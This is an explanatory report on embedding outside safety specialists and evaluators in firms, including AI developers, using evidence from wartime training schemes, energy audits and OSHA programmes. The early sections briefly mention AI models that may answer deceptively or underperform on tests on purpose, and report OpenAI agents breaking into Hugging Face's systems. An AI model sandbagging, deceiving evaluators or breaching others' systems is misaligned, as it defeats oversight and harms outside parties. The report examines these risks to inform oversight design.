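# Placing government-trained and independent safety specialists inside AI developers

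## What a placement is and how its effect can be measured

In a placement, a specialist who trained outside a firm works inside it for days, months or years, with access to its staff and systems. The usual aim is to get the firm to run its dangerous work more safely. For example, government inspectors keep offices at American nuclear plants, and small American businesses can call in a safety consultant for free. AI companies adopted the practice late. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such visit to March 2026, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host independent evaluators. All these arrangements raise the questions of whether firms do what the specialist recommends and why some firms let the specialist in while others refuse.

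Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier AI developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those that trail the best by no more than a year on a broad set of tests. A company counts as a developer if it trains such a system from scratch or substantially extends what an existing one can do, but not if it only builds a product on someone else's model.

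Tests of the finished product, which anyone can run, miss a good deal because a developer may use its most dangerous systems only in-house and may withhold details that would help criminals get round its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues also expect that models may increasingly give deceptive answers or do badly in tests on purpose. Much of the risk also lies in how the company uses its own AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision): what the agents can access, who monitors them, and what happens when an alarm goes off. A developer could build a replica of this setup for outside testers, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the testers would struggle to check that it matched the constantly changing original.

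### Five questions

The definition of a placement covers very different people. They can be sorted by who trains them, who employs and pays them, what they may compel the firm to do, whom they report to, and whether the firm can refuse to have them.

An adviser can recommend changes but not compel them. *On-Site Consultation*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), describes an example. OSHA offers employers a free, confidential visit that is separate from its inspections and carries no citations or penalties. This still involves a little compulsion, because the employer must promise beforehand to correct any serious hazard found.

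A resident inspector is a government employee stationed at a firm's site with a legal right of access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, has at least two at each plant, according to the definition in its *Resident Inspector*. NRC explains that they inspect under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and give their findings to the plant's management. They can start enforcement action if they find a violation, though they need regional managers' approval, according to an NRC job notice.

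A delegate is a firm's own employee whom a government authorises to carry out one of its functions, such as certifying that an aircraft part meets the rules. Delegates stretch the definition of a placement, because only their authority comes from outside the firm.

An embedded evaluator (OpenAI uses the word "assessor") is an independent specialist who examines an AI developer from within. In the fullest version of the role, the evaluator has employee-like access, meaning access to systems, documents and colleagues comparable to that of staff who do similar work.

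| | Adviser | Resident inspector | Delegate | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains them? | An agency, university or other outside body | The regulator | Mostly the firm | An independent evaluation organisation |
| Who employs and pays them? | Usually the outside body | The government | The firm | The evaluation organisation, with money from donors, developers or both |
| What may they compel? | Nothing beyond what the firm has promised | Access, and corrections through the regulator | They can withhold an approval that the firm needs | Nothing beyond what the contract provides |
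| To whom do they report? | The firm | The regulator, with findings also to plant management | The firm and the government | The developer and, if the contract allows, its board, the public or a government body |
| Can the firm refuse? | Yes | No | Usually, since the firm seeks the authority | Yes, unless it has bound itself |

The boundaries are less clear than they look in the table, particularly for refusal, which comes in degrees. A developer can admit an evaluator and still decline a request for particular records, or insist on an exit clause that lets it block the findings. Reporting also comes in degrees, which Charnock and colleagues rank by how high an evaluator can take an unresolved concern. The lowest level has no escalation procedure. The levels above it allow escalation to, in ascending order, a senior employee responsible for safety, the board or another oversight body, and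 a government agency. An evaluator who can go to the government has quite a different job from one who can't, even if both have the same access inside the developer.

### Admission, adoption and harm

Admitting a specialist, adopting their recommendations and reducing harm are separate outcomes, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A firm can admit a specialist and then ignore everything they recommend. It can also adopt every recommendation and have just as many accidents as before, because the recommendations were poor or the danger lay somewhere else. A signed agreement with an evaluator establishes that the firm will admit someone, but not that anything in the firm will change.

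The standard measure of the middle outcome is the adoption rate, the share of recommended practices that a firm puts into effect. This measure is crude because it gives a new warning sign the same weight as a redesigned control room and can count a rule that exists only on paper. It also leaves out whatever the firm did before the specialist arrived. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects an independent review may invest earlier in safeguards. If so, the adoption rate omits the part of the benefit that comes from expecting the visit.

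Harm is the most important outcome, and the hardest to measure when accidents are rare. Suppose a firm has one serious accident every ten years on average, and a placement does nothing to change that. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none in the five years after the specialist arrives is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Five years without a serious accident is therefore very weak evidence that the placement worked. Common injuries are easier to study, but measuring how many were prevented still requires an estimate of how many would have happened otherwise. OSHA's *On-Site Consultation Program* credits the agency's visits with preventing more than 8,700 workplace injuries a year, a figure that depends on such an estimate.

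### Why a firm adopts a practice

The basic model of the firm's choice needs three quantities. B is the private benefit of a safety practice to the firm itself, such as fewer breakdowns. C is what the practice costs the firm, including staff time and delay. H is the harm that the practice avoids for everybody else. Then:

- the firm adopts the practice when B > C;
- society gains from the practice when B + H > C.

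Problems arise when a practice satisfies the second condition but fails the first. Suppose a practice costs $10 million, saves the firm $6 million and spares outsiders $20 million of damage. Society as a whole would gain $16 million, but the firm would lose $4 million, so it would decline the practice even if it understood the risk accurately.

A specialist with no power over the firm can still change its decision in two ways. One is to reveal B. If the managers think the practice will save $6 million and the specialist shows them that it will save $12 million, they will adopt it out of self-interest. The other is to lower C, by bringing a method that already works elsewhere or by training the staff, so that a $10 million job becomes a $5 million one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting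 outside testers, which is an argument about unrecognised B.

B may be large. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting afterwards that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Those losses belong in B, since better controls would have saved OpenAI the money, while Hugging Face's losses belong in H.

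But once a specialist has revealed all of B and cut C as far as possible, they have nothing more to offer the firm if C still exceeds B. The firm then gains from the practice only if it bears some of H. Let θ be the share of H that the firm bears. The firm now adopts the practice when B + θH > C, or θ > (C − B)/H. With the original figures, the threshold is (10 − 6)/20, so the firm has to bear more than a fifth of the harm to outsiders before it gains from the practice.

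Liability, insurance, regulation, customers and conscience can each raise θ, but most of them are unsettled for AI developers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over Hugging Face and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but a lawsuit raises θ only if it succeeds or the firm fears that it will. Insurers could charge careless developers more, but Brundage and colleagues note that some exclude AI-related harm altogether, partly because they lack the data to price it. On regulation, Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to retain an outside auditor every year. Customers can reward a careful developer only if they can tell it from a careless one that spends less and makes the same claims. Conscience is the hardest of the five to measure, but a manager who doesn't want to hurt people gives H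 some weight.

The answers to the five questions affect how a placement can change θ. An adviser who keeps everything confidential can change it only by appealing to the managers' conscience. An evaluator who publishes gives customers, insurers and courts findings they can act on. A resident inspector can bring in regulation directly.

Admitting a specialist is also a choice, with its own benefits and drawbacks. The more a specialist would raise θ, the less a firm that is free to refuse will want one. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that at their own top level, developers may become less willing to take part if evaluators can report to a government. They also see that voluntary schemes can expose well-meaning firms to legal risks that firms outside the schemes avoid. They cite the US bank Capital One, which commissioned a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems and was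 then ordered by a federal court to hand it over.

### The selection effect

If firms choose whether to accept a specialist, the ones that accept probably already differed from the rest. Overlooking this difference leads to an error called the selection effect. To see how large the error can be, suppose researchers count how many practices on a standard safety list each firm follows before and after the placements.

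| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that accept a specialist | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Firms that refuse | 28% | 30% | +2 points |
| Gap between them | 32 points | 40 points | +8 points |

We can estimate the specialists' effect by subtracting the gain among the firms that refused them from the gain among the firms that accepted them, which gives 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It gives a better estimate than comparing only the percentages in the final column, 70% and 30%, because 32 points of that 40-point gap existed before any specialist arrived.

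The 8-point estimate assumes that, without the specialists, the firms that accepted them would have improved by the same 2 points as the firms that refused. Nobody can check this directly, and it could be wrong in either direction. A new chief executive who worries about safety may invite a specialist and also start adopting practices on her own account. If firms like hers would have gained 7 points anyway, the specialists contributed only 3. Refusing firms may also copy what their competitors learn from specialists, in which case the 2-point baseline is too high and the estimate understates the specialists' effect. The starting figures may also be wrong, since before a placement they often come from the firms themselves. If the accepting firms actually started at 50% and not 60%, their real gain was 20 points.

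The assumption looks much more plausible if the two groups followed similar trends for several years before the placements. A lottery among firms that have asked for a specialist is better still. Some get one now and the rest wait a year, so the groups no longer differ in willingness. Neither method shows what would happen if a law forced specialists on the firms that refused. Those firms may have refused because the practices burden them more or benefit them less, so an effect of 8 points among volunteers might not carry over to them.

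AI developers are a poor sample for measuring the effect of placements because there are few of them and they choose how much to work with outside evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found standing relationships with outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, and more variable engagement at Meta, Mistral and xAI. Charnock and colleagues warn that the timing of visits can also be selective, because a developer that decides case by case may invite evaluators when it expects a good result.

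### Capture

Capture is an overseer's drift towards the interests or outlook of the firm they oversee. It can happen because the overseer depends on the firm for fees or hopes for a job there. It can also happen through familiarity, without bad faith, since people who share an office for years come to see problems the same way. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI evaluators must also stay on good terms with the developer to get access to the next model, which may discourage unwelcome findings.

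Capture also makes the adoption rate an unreliable measure. If an evaluator makes 20 recommendations and the firm adopts 12, the adoption rate is 60%. If a captured successor drops the ones that would annoy management and makes only 10, of which the firm adopts 9, the rate rises to 90% even though the firm has put three fewer practices into effect. A very high rate may mean that the specialist is persuasive or has stopped asking for anything difficult. Distinguishing the two requires the list of recommendations, preferably held by someone who doesn't work at the site.

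The usual defences put some distance between the overseer and the firm. NRC (2022) discourages resident inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees, requires them to disclose earlier relationships with plant staff, and limits them to seven years at any one plant. Each time an inspector is replaced, the newcomer has to learn the site from scratch. For AI developers, where few people have the skills to rotate, Charnock and colleagues propose that others from the evaluator's organisation, who do not work inside the developer, periodically review the findings.

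## Government trainers in American war plants, 1940–45

In August 1940, a US defence commission founded Training Within Industry (TWI), which sent instructors into private war plants to teach supervisors how to run their departments better. The training dealt mainly with production and only a little with safety. TWI is nevertheless a useful test of whether firms change their practices after letting outsiders in, because it was voluntary and thousands of firms that asked for an instructor never got one, so they can be compared with the firms that did.

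Businesspeople ran most of the Training Within Industry (TWI) programme. According to a 1941 bulletin of the Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense, which founded TWI, the two directors were on loan from the oil company Socony-Vacuum and the manufacturer Western Electric. Most of the district directors were unpaid executives. In *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021) used archival records to reconstruct how the training worked. Private firms lent most of the instructors, and government agencies supplied the rest. To save time, TWI prepared each instructor to teach only one of its three modules. In a fifty-hour course, instructors took the module as pupils and then practised teaching it. Afterwards they taught it at firms in their home area, often including their own employer, before returning to their ordinary jobs.

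Inside a plant, an instructor taught groups of up to ten supervisors or managers in five two-hour sessions. After an opening demonstration, the trainees spent much of the time showing how they would apply the method to their own work. A large firm needed weeks or months to train everyone. By 1945, TWI had trained 1.75 million people at a direct cost of about $88 each in 2020 prices.

The Job Instructions module taught supervisors how to train new workers, and covered machine maintenance, lighting, tidy floors and safety measures. Job Relations taught them to manage and motivate people, and Job Methods to improve the production process. None of this was original. Channing Dooley, the director, on loan from Socony-Vacuum, wrote that "the only new thing is that something was done about getting them used".

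Training Within Industry (TWI) first planned to advise each firm on its particular problems, but it didn't have the staff. Its instructors were therefore closer to teachers than advisers, and they had no power over the firm. In its brochure *More Production Through Training*, TWI recommended training to all war plants, but it soon decided to train only the firms that wanted it, because the courses failed without top management's support. Each firm then named a representative, through whom TWI checked whether the new practices stayed in use.

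### What the training changed

Any firm with a war contract could apply. Bianchi and Giorcelli count 25,393 eligible firms, of which 11,575 applied. TWI had too few instructors and reached only 6,056 of them. The other 5,519 applicants form the comparison group. Since both groups had volunteered, willingness to accept a trainer can't explain the difference between them.

The estimates come from a difference-in-differences analysis of company accounts from 1935 to 1955. For each trained firm, years are counted from its first course. For each untrained firm, they are counted from the year the first firm in the same local group of applicants began training. Trained firms are compared with firms that never received training, not with firms trained later.

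Within a year of the training, sales at the trained firms were 5.3% higher than they would otherwise have been. The gain peaked at 21.7% in the eighth year and was still 16% in the tenth. Productivity, meaning output for a given quantity of inputs, rose by 6% at first and by 27% after ten years.

The accounts also suggest which practices the firms adopted. The table compares firms that took a single module with firms that took none.

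| Item in the firm's accounts | Module | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on worker injuries | Job Instructions | −2% | −4% | −6% |
| Spending on machine repairs | Job Instructions | −1% | −3% | −6% |
| Share of firms reporting spending on job training | Job Relations | +4 points | +63 points | +93 points |
| Share of firms reporting spending on marketing | Job Methods | +4 points | +66 points | +93 points |
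| Value of inventory | Job Methods | −1% | −7% | −10% |

Firms improved the practices their own module had covered and hardly any others, so the content of the training mattered, not just the attention of a visitor. Adoption was also slow, so a measurement of job training or marketing after one year would have found an effect of 4 percentage points and missed nearly all of what came later.

Firms also kept using the practices after the people who had learned them left. Between 4% and 73% of a firm's top executives left after the training, yet even the firms with the highest turnover kept large gains in sales and productivity. By contrast, the Innovation Growth Lab reports that plants in a later peacetime consulting experiment eventually dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Firms that TWI trained early gained more than those it trained late, which Bianchi and Giorcelli attribute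 to the extra follow-up the early firms received before the programme closed in September 1945.

The injury figures are harder to interpret because reported injuries can rise even as a plant becomes safer. Firms that took Job Instructions spent less on injuries but reported more of them in TWI's surveys. Bianchi and Giorcelli suspect that these firms got better at recording minor accidents while serious ones declined. The surveys covered only trained firms and ended in 1945, so the increase could also reflect an influx of inexperienced wartime workers.

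The trained firms' suppliers and customers also became more productive and began to copy the practices their partners had learned. They did not copy the Job Instructions practices, perhaps because managers of different firms rarely discuss how to train a machine operator. War contractors that were merely near trained firms, and had never applied for the training, did not change.

In the terms of the previous section, TWI worked by showing firms the private benefit of a practice (B) and lowering its cost (C). Because the practices made money for the firms that adopted them, the results are encouraging for safety measures that a firm would want if it understood them, but they are a poor guide to measures that cost the firm more than they save it.

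### What else could explain the gains

Within each local group, TWI trained firms in the order they applied. Early applicants may have already been better managed, so a simple comparison could overstate the effect of the training. Bianchi and Giorcelli therefore compare firms in the same county and industry that applied on the same date. They argue that these firms differed mostly in whether their local group happened to have enough instructors.

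Bianchi and Giorcelli's checks support the argument. Sales, productivity and profitability followed the same trends in trained and untrained firms during the five years before the training. Fifteen characteristics of the firms, including size and strikes, did not jointly predict which firms would be trained. Bianchi and Giorcelli also re-estimated the effects using only the differences in training that came from the local mix of instructors, and got similar results. The trained firms won no more war contracts than the untrained ones, before or after the training, so government favour does not explain their success.

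Unequal survival is a more serious problem. Ten years on, 90% of the trained firms were still in business, compared with 64% of the untrained. The main estimates cover only survivors, so the two groups may no longer be comparable even if they were at the start. To test this, Bianchi and Giorcelli reran the analysis without the quarter of trained firms that had been strongest before the training, and then without the weakest quarter instead. The results barely changed. This rules out a large bias from differences between firms before the training, but not from changes afterwards. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* (2024), an econometrics paper, lists the study among those in which unequal survival and the movement of firms between industries complicate the productivity estimates.

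Competition could also inflate the estimated gains. If a trained firm took customers from an untrained applicant, the method counts those sales twice, as the trained firm's gain and as the other's loss. Bianchi and Giorcelli looked for harm to nearby contractors that had never applied and found none. But the comparison group consists of applicants, which were larger and more productive than those contractors and may have competed more directly with the trained firms.

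Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in a comment with the same title as the original study, reproduced its main findings and showed that they hold for other samples and other versions of the method. Because they used the original study's data, they could not check for errors in how the data were put together.

There is some reason to worry about such errors. The 2021 working paper puts the applicants' workforce at about 12 million in 1939, or 40% of American manufacturing workers, which implies 30 million people in manufacturing. Yet the Department of Labor's *Thirty-First Annual Report of the Secretary of Labor* (1944) puts the country's entire civilian labour force at about 54 million in 1943, which it calls a record. The applicants also look strangely young for big military suppliers. The average one dated from 1931 but had six plants and about 1,000 employees by 1939, and none dated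 from before 1912. The problem may be in the comparison with the census, which the estimates don't use, or in the company records, which would be more serious. Until someone rebuilds the dataset from the archives, the exact percentages deserve less trust than the successful replication suggests.

### The wartime safety men

A smaller scheme came closer to placing safety specialists in firms. In June 1940, the Department of Labor's National Committee for the Conservation of Manpower in War Industries began helping government contractors control accidents and occupational disease in their plants. Its members came from companies, trade unions, safety councils and government. The entry *Department of Labor* in a wartime government manual describes the committee's consultants as "dollar-a-year safety men". They worked for private companies and spent part of their time advising other plants nearby.

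These men worked for other companies and visited the plants they advised. They were neither resident there nor career government inspectors. The committee's representative for the Chicago region, for instance, was from the American Can Company, and its representative in Houston was from the Texas Company, an oil producer. The government therefore got people who already knew how to run a safety programme in a working factory. It also asked managers to admit another company's employee, which is easier when the two companies do not compete, as when one makes cans and the other makes shells.

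The committee's safety men could only advise, but their department had some power over the same plants. The Walsh-Healey Act of 1936 required government supply contracts worth more than $10,000 to include safety and health terms. The Secretary of Labor set these standards and supervised their enforcement through a separate division. A manager who ignored the safety men's advice might therefore have worried about a visit from that division.

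The committee also trained people who already worked in the plants. *Industrial Health and Safety*, a War Production Board pamphlet for trade unions, describes a free industrial safety course that the committee offered with the US Office of Education. Students attended two two-hour classes a week for 16 weeks, usually in the evening, and did another 39 hours of preparation. Applicants needed a high-school education or its equivalent. They also had to sit on a safety committee or be able to use their connection with labour to press managers or workers for safer practices.

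The syllabus covered machinery, falls, electrical hazards, explosions and occupational disease. It also set aside two hours of class for the cost of accidents and four for "arousing and maintaining interest in safety". The Department of Labor safety engineers who wrote the course evidently expected that their students would have to persuade people. Graduates went back to their plants with outside training but no new authority. Unlike visiting consultants, they were there every day and could see whether a hazard, such as a missing guard rail, had been fixed.

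The Department of Labor claimed that lost-time accidents (those that keep a worker off the job) fell by 75% in a "test check" of 10,000 factories that its staff and consultants had visited and helped. This figure covers the department's visits in general, so the committee's volunteers may have made only some of them.

This is weak evidence that the visits worked. The department compared the factories only with their own past, not with similar factories it hadn't visited. If it chose plants with bad recent records, many would have improved anyway. Suppose each plant in a group normally has 20 lost-time accidents a year, and the visitors arrive just after a year with 40. A return to normal would look like a 50% improvement even if the visitors had done nothing. Plants may also have changed how they recorded accidents, as those in the TWI surveys perhaps did. The department was also reporting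 to Congress on its own success.

National totals can't settle the question either. The War Production Board counted 36,500 deaths and more than 4.6 million other casualties at work in 1942 and 1943. In the first half of 1944, manufacturing alone had 377,000 disabling injuries. These numbers show that the danger was enormous and that much of it remained after four years of the committee's work. But they are counts, not rates, and don't separate the plants that received help from those that didn't.

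### Why firms took part

The war is the obvious explanation. Orders had outgrown what many factories could produce, the draft was taking their workers, and the replacements needed training. Accidents made the shortage worse. A bulletin from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1945) reports that the president of an association of government labour officials called them the greatest single obstacle to keeping enough people at work. In peacetime, a firm could often replace an injured machinist quickly. In 1943 it might not find anyone, so it had more to gain from preventing the injury.

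But these pressures don't explain why some firms applied to TWI and others didn't. Every eligible firm had a war contract, yet more than half turned down the free training. According to Bianchi and Giorcelli, the draft took 23% of the workers at firms that applied and 20% at firms that did not. That difference is too small to explain much. The clearest difference was that applicants were larger and more productive. A large firm can more easily spare ten supervisors for an afternoon, and it has more supervisors who can use what it learns.

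The firms that did not apply might have gained just as much. Bianchi and Giorcelli repeated their analysis on 2,223 applicants that resembled the non-applicants in size, location and productivity. The effects on sales and productivity were about the same, and the effect on profitability was smaller but still lasted. This is suggestive, but the method could not match firms on their managers' attitude to outsiders, which may be what kept the others from applying.

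Patriotism is harder to assess, because nobody measured it. It probably did more to increase the supply of trainers than the demand for them. Executives worked without pay, and firms lent out experienced staff even though they were short of people. A peacetime scheme would have to pay for that expertise. Self-interest is enough to explain why firms accepted the training, without any hope of favours in return, since trained firms won no extra contracts.

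American interest in TWI faded after 1945. Its printed materials remained on sale, and a private successor took the courses to 27 countries, including Japan, where they influenced Toyota's methods. Bianchi and Giorcelli find no sign that the American contractors that had passed up the training tried to adopt it later. They suggest that managers in a booming economy saw outside trainers as interference, and that the manuals were less useful without skilled instructors. War orders, the labour shortage caused by the draft and the supply of free instructors all declined at about the same time, so we can't tell from the loss of interest which had mattered most.

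## Energy audits, safety consultations and other free advice that firms may decline

The US government still offers private firms free expert advice that they may ignore, and one of its energy programs has an unusually detailed record of what firms do with that advice. Since 1976, the Industrial Assessment Centers have sent teams of engineering students and professors into small and medium-sized factories to find ways to cut energy bills. Some months later, the teams phone each plant to ask which recommendations it carried out.

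*Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analysed the records for 1981 to 2000. A plant qualified if it had fewer than 500 employees, an annual energy bill of $100,000 to $2 million, and nobody on staff who could do the assessment. The assessment team studied the plant's bills, interviewed its managers, toured the site and took measurements, for example to find air leaks. It then sent the managers a report. Each assessment cost the government about $7,000.

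The teams made 38,920 energy recommendations at 9,034 plants, which adopted 53% of them. This figure overstates the work done, because it includes recommendations that managers said they would definitely carry out within a year of the call and some that plants carried out only in part. About a fifth of the plants adopted every recommendation, and another fifth adopted none.

Anderson and Newell could not tell how many of the adopted projects would have gone ahead without an audit. Comments in the records suggest that the plants would soon have done a few of them anyway, and that some plant managers had already thought of a project and used the audit to convince their superiors that it would pay. A specialist can therefore be useful to a firm without telling it anything new.

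### How fast a project had to pay

The average recommendation cost $7,400 to carry out and would save an estimated $5,600 a year. Its payback period, the time it takes for the savings to cover the cost, is about 1.3 years. If the new equipment lasts ten years and the firm discounts future savings at 10% a year, the savings are worth about $34,400 today, nearly five times the cost. Under the simple model in the first section, the firm should clearly adopt the project.

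In practice, a plant was about as likely to refuse a recommendation as to adopt it. For each plant that had adopted some recommendations and refused others, Anderson and Newell estimated a payback cut-off by taking the midpoint between the longest payback it accepted and the shortest it refused. The median cut-off was 1.2 years, so the typical plant would have turned down the average project. For equipment that lasts ten years, a 1.2-year cut-off means demanding a return of about 80% a year. About 79% of plants had a cut-off below two years. These estimates fit an earlier survey of audited small manufacturers, in which 85% called a payback of more than two years financially unattractive.

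A safety measure can easily fail this test even when it would save the firm money. Suppose a machine guard costs $7,400 and removes a 3% yearly chance of an accident that would cost the firm $100,000. It saves $3,000 a year on average, a payback of about two and a half years, so at least 79% of these plants would probably refuse it. Yet over ten years, at the same 10% discount rate, the savings would be worth more than twice the guard's cost. The manager would also see no saving in most years, whereas a more efficient motor lowers every electricity bill. Many other safety measures mainly protect outsiders and don't pay for themselves.

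Plants responded more to upfront cost than to future savings. Anderson and Newell compared recommendations made to the same plant, so that differences in plants' general willingness to adopt would not distort the result. A 10% higher cost reduced the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10% higher annual saving raised it by only 0.6. Before rounding, the response to cost was about 40% stronger. Perhaps managers trusted a supplier's quotation more than a forecast of savings. Projects above about $10,000 also often needed approval from the firm's capital budget, which involved more people. This gives a specialist with limited time a reason to try making a measure cheaper before trying to prove that its benefits are larger.

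The government has also tried to lower the cost of acting on this advice. A programme listed on the Department of Energy's *DOE Office of Manufacturing & Energy Supply Chains (MESC)* page offered smaller manufacturers grants of up to $300,000 per recommendation if the firm paid half.

### What the plants refused, and why

Financial return only partly explains which recommendations plants accepted. Plants rejected about 30% of recommendations even when the payback period was close to zero, and accepted about 30% even when it was close to nine years. The type of project also mattered.

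| Type of recommendation | Adoption rate | Average cost | Average payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors and air compressors | 60% | $5,300 | 1.2 years |
| Furnaces, ovens and boilers | 56% | $5,100 | 1.0 year |
| Lighting, ventilation and buildings | 51% | $6,200 | 1.5 years |
| Operations, such as scheduling and maintenance | 50% | $2,600 | 0.9 years |
| Steam, heat recovery and cooling | 44% | $9,000 | 1.2 years |
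| Industrial design | 38% | $34,000 | 1.4 years |
| Electrical power | 30% | $287,100 | 1.8 years |

Surprisingly, plants refused half of the recommended changes to operations, even though these were the cheapest and paid back the fastest. Anderson and Newell suspect that the changes had costs the auditors had not counted, such as stopping production for a while. Safety specialists often recommend changes of this kind, which require people to work differently but need little new equipment, and firms may decline them even when they are cheap.

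From about 1991, the teams also recorded why plants refused. In 27% of the 12,147 cases with a stated reason, the plant was "still considering" the recommendation, so many of these refusals were delays. About 7% of the recommendations were too expensive at the outset, another 7% ran into cash-flow problems, and for 7% the plant lacked the staff to analyse or install them. Managers said 6% were not worthwhile and complained about the return on 5%. They cited bureaucratic restrictions in only 2% of cases and simply disagreed with the recommendation in 2.4%.

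These reasons don't show whether the plants were wrong to refuse. Anderson and Newell classed up to 93% of the refusals as possibly economic, but also up to 82% as possibly institutional, because an answer such as "impractical" fits both. The auditors may also have been too optimistic. Earlier studies of energy-saving programmes run by utilities found that actual savings were typically 50% to 80% of those predicted. If the average recommendation saved only half of what the auditors predicted, it would take 2.6 years to pay for itself, and a cautious manager would have had better grounds for refusing it. Few plants reported what their projects actually cost and saved, so the records don't settle the question.

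The centres are now called Industrial Training and Assessment Centers. By the end of August 2026, they had made 170,025 recommendations in 23,126 assessments, according to the Department of Energy's *Saving Energy and Reducing Costs for Small and Medium-sized US Manufacturers*. The department's *Industrial Assessment Centers (IACs)*, an archived page from 2020, says assessments typically identified savings of more than $130,000 a year per plant, of which the plant achieved nearly $50,000, or a little under 40%, in the first year.

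### Safety advice on request

OSHA's On-Site Consultation Program, which dates from 1975, applies a similar idea to workplace safety. The consultants work for state agencies or universities. The Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1908 Consultation Agreements* (2024) allows them to visit only when the employer asks. The employer can limit the visit to one process or hazard, but must let the consultant talk to workers. A consultant who notices another hazard must address it too.

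For each serious hazard, the consultant and the employer agree on a plan and a date for correcting it. The employer posts the list of hazards where the affected workers can read it. An employer who has made a good-faith effort can get an extension. One who fails to act is reported to OSHA's enforcement staff, who decide whether to pursue the matter. If workers are in imminent danger, the employer must remove them immediately. A firm can therefore decline the visit, but if it accepts, it must act on the most important recommendations.

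Employers might still fear that asking for help will attract an inspector. OSHA's *Relationship to enforcement* therefore requires consultants and enforcement staff to have separate managers, and forbids consultants to pass a client's name or file to enforcement staff, apart from a few exceptions such as an uncorrected serious hazard. Employers need not tell a later inspector about the consultation. But they can't use a consultant's failure to spot a hazard as a defence, and OSHA may obtain the consultant's report if it independently finds reason to believe that the employer left a serious hazard uncorrected.

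OSHA can also exempt a small employer from routine inspections for at least a year if it corrects every hazard, including the less serious ones, and runs an exemplary safety programme. Inspectors still come after a death or a formal complaint. The exemption gives firms a reason to adopt measures that might not otherwise pay for themselves, but only if they expect to be inspected.

In the 2025 fiscal year, consultants made 22,199 visits, according to OSHA. Of these, 19,361 were initial visits, 1,759 were follow-ups and the rest provided training and assistance. Federal funding was $61.3 million, or about $2,800 per visit. In addition, 1,016 sites held the status that exempts them from routine inspections. The Department of Labor (2025) reported that 98% of visits over the past decade went to worksites with 250 or fewer employees.

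Some firms fail to ask for help because nobody has drawn their attention to the offer. *Using Behavioral Insights to Market a Workplace Safety Program*, by the research firm Abt Associates, describes an experiment covering 97,182 worksites in which sending brochures nearly doubled the rate of requests for services. An earlier experiment tested letters that told employers with high injury rates how to contact a consultant. The letters appear to have raised requests by about a fifth, judging by figures from the Department of Labor (2015), but the difference was significant only at the 90% level. *Evaluation of the OSHA On-site Consultation Program (OSC)*, by Juras, Honnef and colleagues (2015), called the results encouraging but preliminary. Firms that respond to a brochure had not firmly decided against outside advice, so counting every firm without a consultant as a refusal would exaggerate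 their resistance.

Evidence that the visits reduce injuries is much thinner. OSHA (2023) valued the programme's benefits at about $1.5 billion a year, in a working paper that it described as research in progress. Its 2018 paper put them at $1.33 billion, although Facilities Management Advisor reported that another method in the same paper gave only $533 million. The Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene's *Economic Benefits of the OSHA On-Site Consultation Program* reproduces the figures behind the higher 2018 estimate: 1,260,932 workers covered, 37,828 injuries expected among them each year and 9,457 injuries prevented. The expected injuries equal 3% of the workers, and the prevented injuries are exactly a quarter of those expected. OSHA thus seems to have applied a standard injury rate and a standard reduction, without counting injuries at the sites that consultants had visited. If OSHA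 assumed the reduction, the estimate shows only what the programme would be worth if it worked.

### Inspections that firms can't decline

There is better evidence for compulsory inspections. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which guards against the selection effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen, and tracked how each group changed over time.

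Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. The sample of 818 workplaces could have been too small to detect a small loss, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that inspections cripple businesses. The fall in compensation costs also suggests that employers had overlooked some private benefit (B), although whether the corrections paid for themselves depends on what they cost.

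Inspectors point out hazards and can also penalise the firm, two roles that the consultation programme is meant to keep apart. The study can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the threat, so it doesn't show how much an adviser who couldn't penalise firms would have achieved at the same workplaces. It also doesn't show that consultation is less effective, because firms that ask for help may tell a consultant about problems they would hide from an inspector.

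OSHA now wants to combine enforcement and advice further. Its budget request for 2027 would shift the equivalent of 39 full-time posts from enforcement to advice. Inspectors would offer employers help during every inspection, an estimated 15,421 times in the year. Firms that would never have requested advice would then receive it from someone who can also cite them for a violation.

### Consultants who stayed for months

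Energy auditors and safety consultants usually leave after a short visit. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested how much more a longer stay achieves. Textile plants near Mumbai, India, received free help from an international consulting firm. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at each plant. They then stayed another four months at a randomly chosen group of plants to help managers carry out the recommendations.

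The recommendations covered 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, tracking inventory and maintaining machines on a schedule. The plants with the longer placement raised their use of these practices from about 26% to 63%. Those that received only the diagnosis improved by 12 percentage points, so the extra four months added about 26 points. This suggests that many firms need help carrying out advice as well as the advice itself. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the plants that got the full programme.

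As in the energy audits, plants were quickest to adopt practices that were easy or seemed likely to bring an early gain. But the experiment was small, and only 17 of the 66 firms that the researchers approached agreed to take part, so the results may not apply to the other 49.

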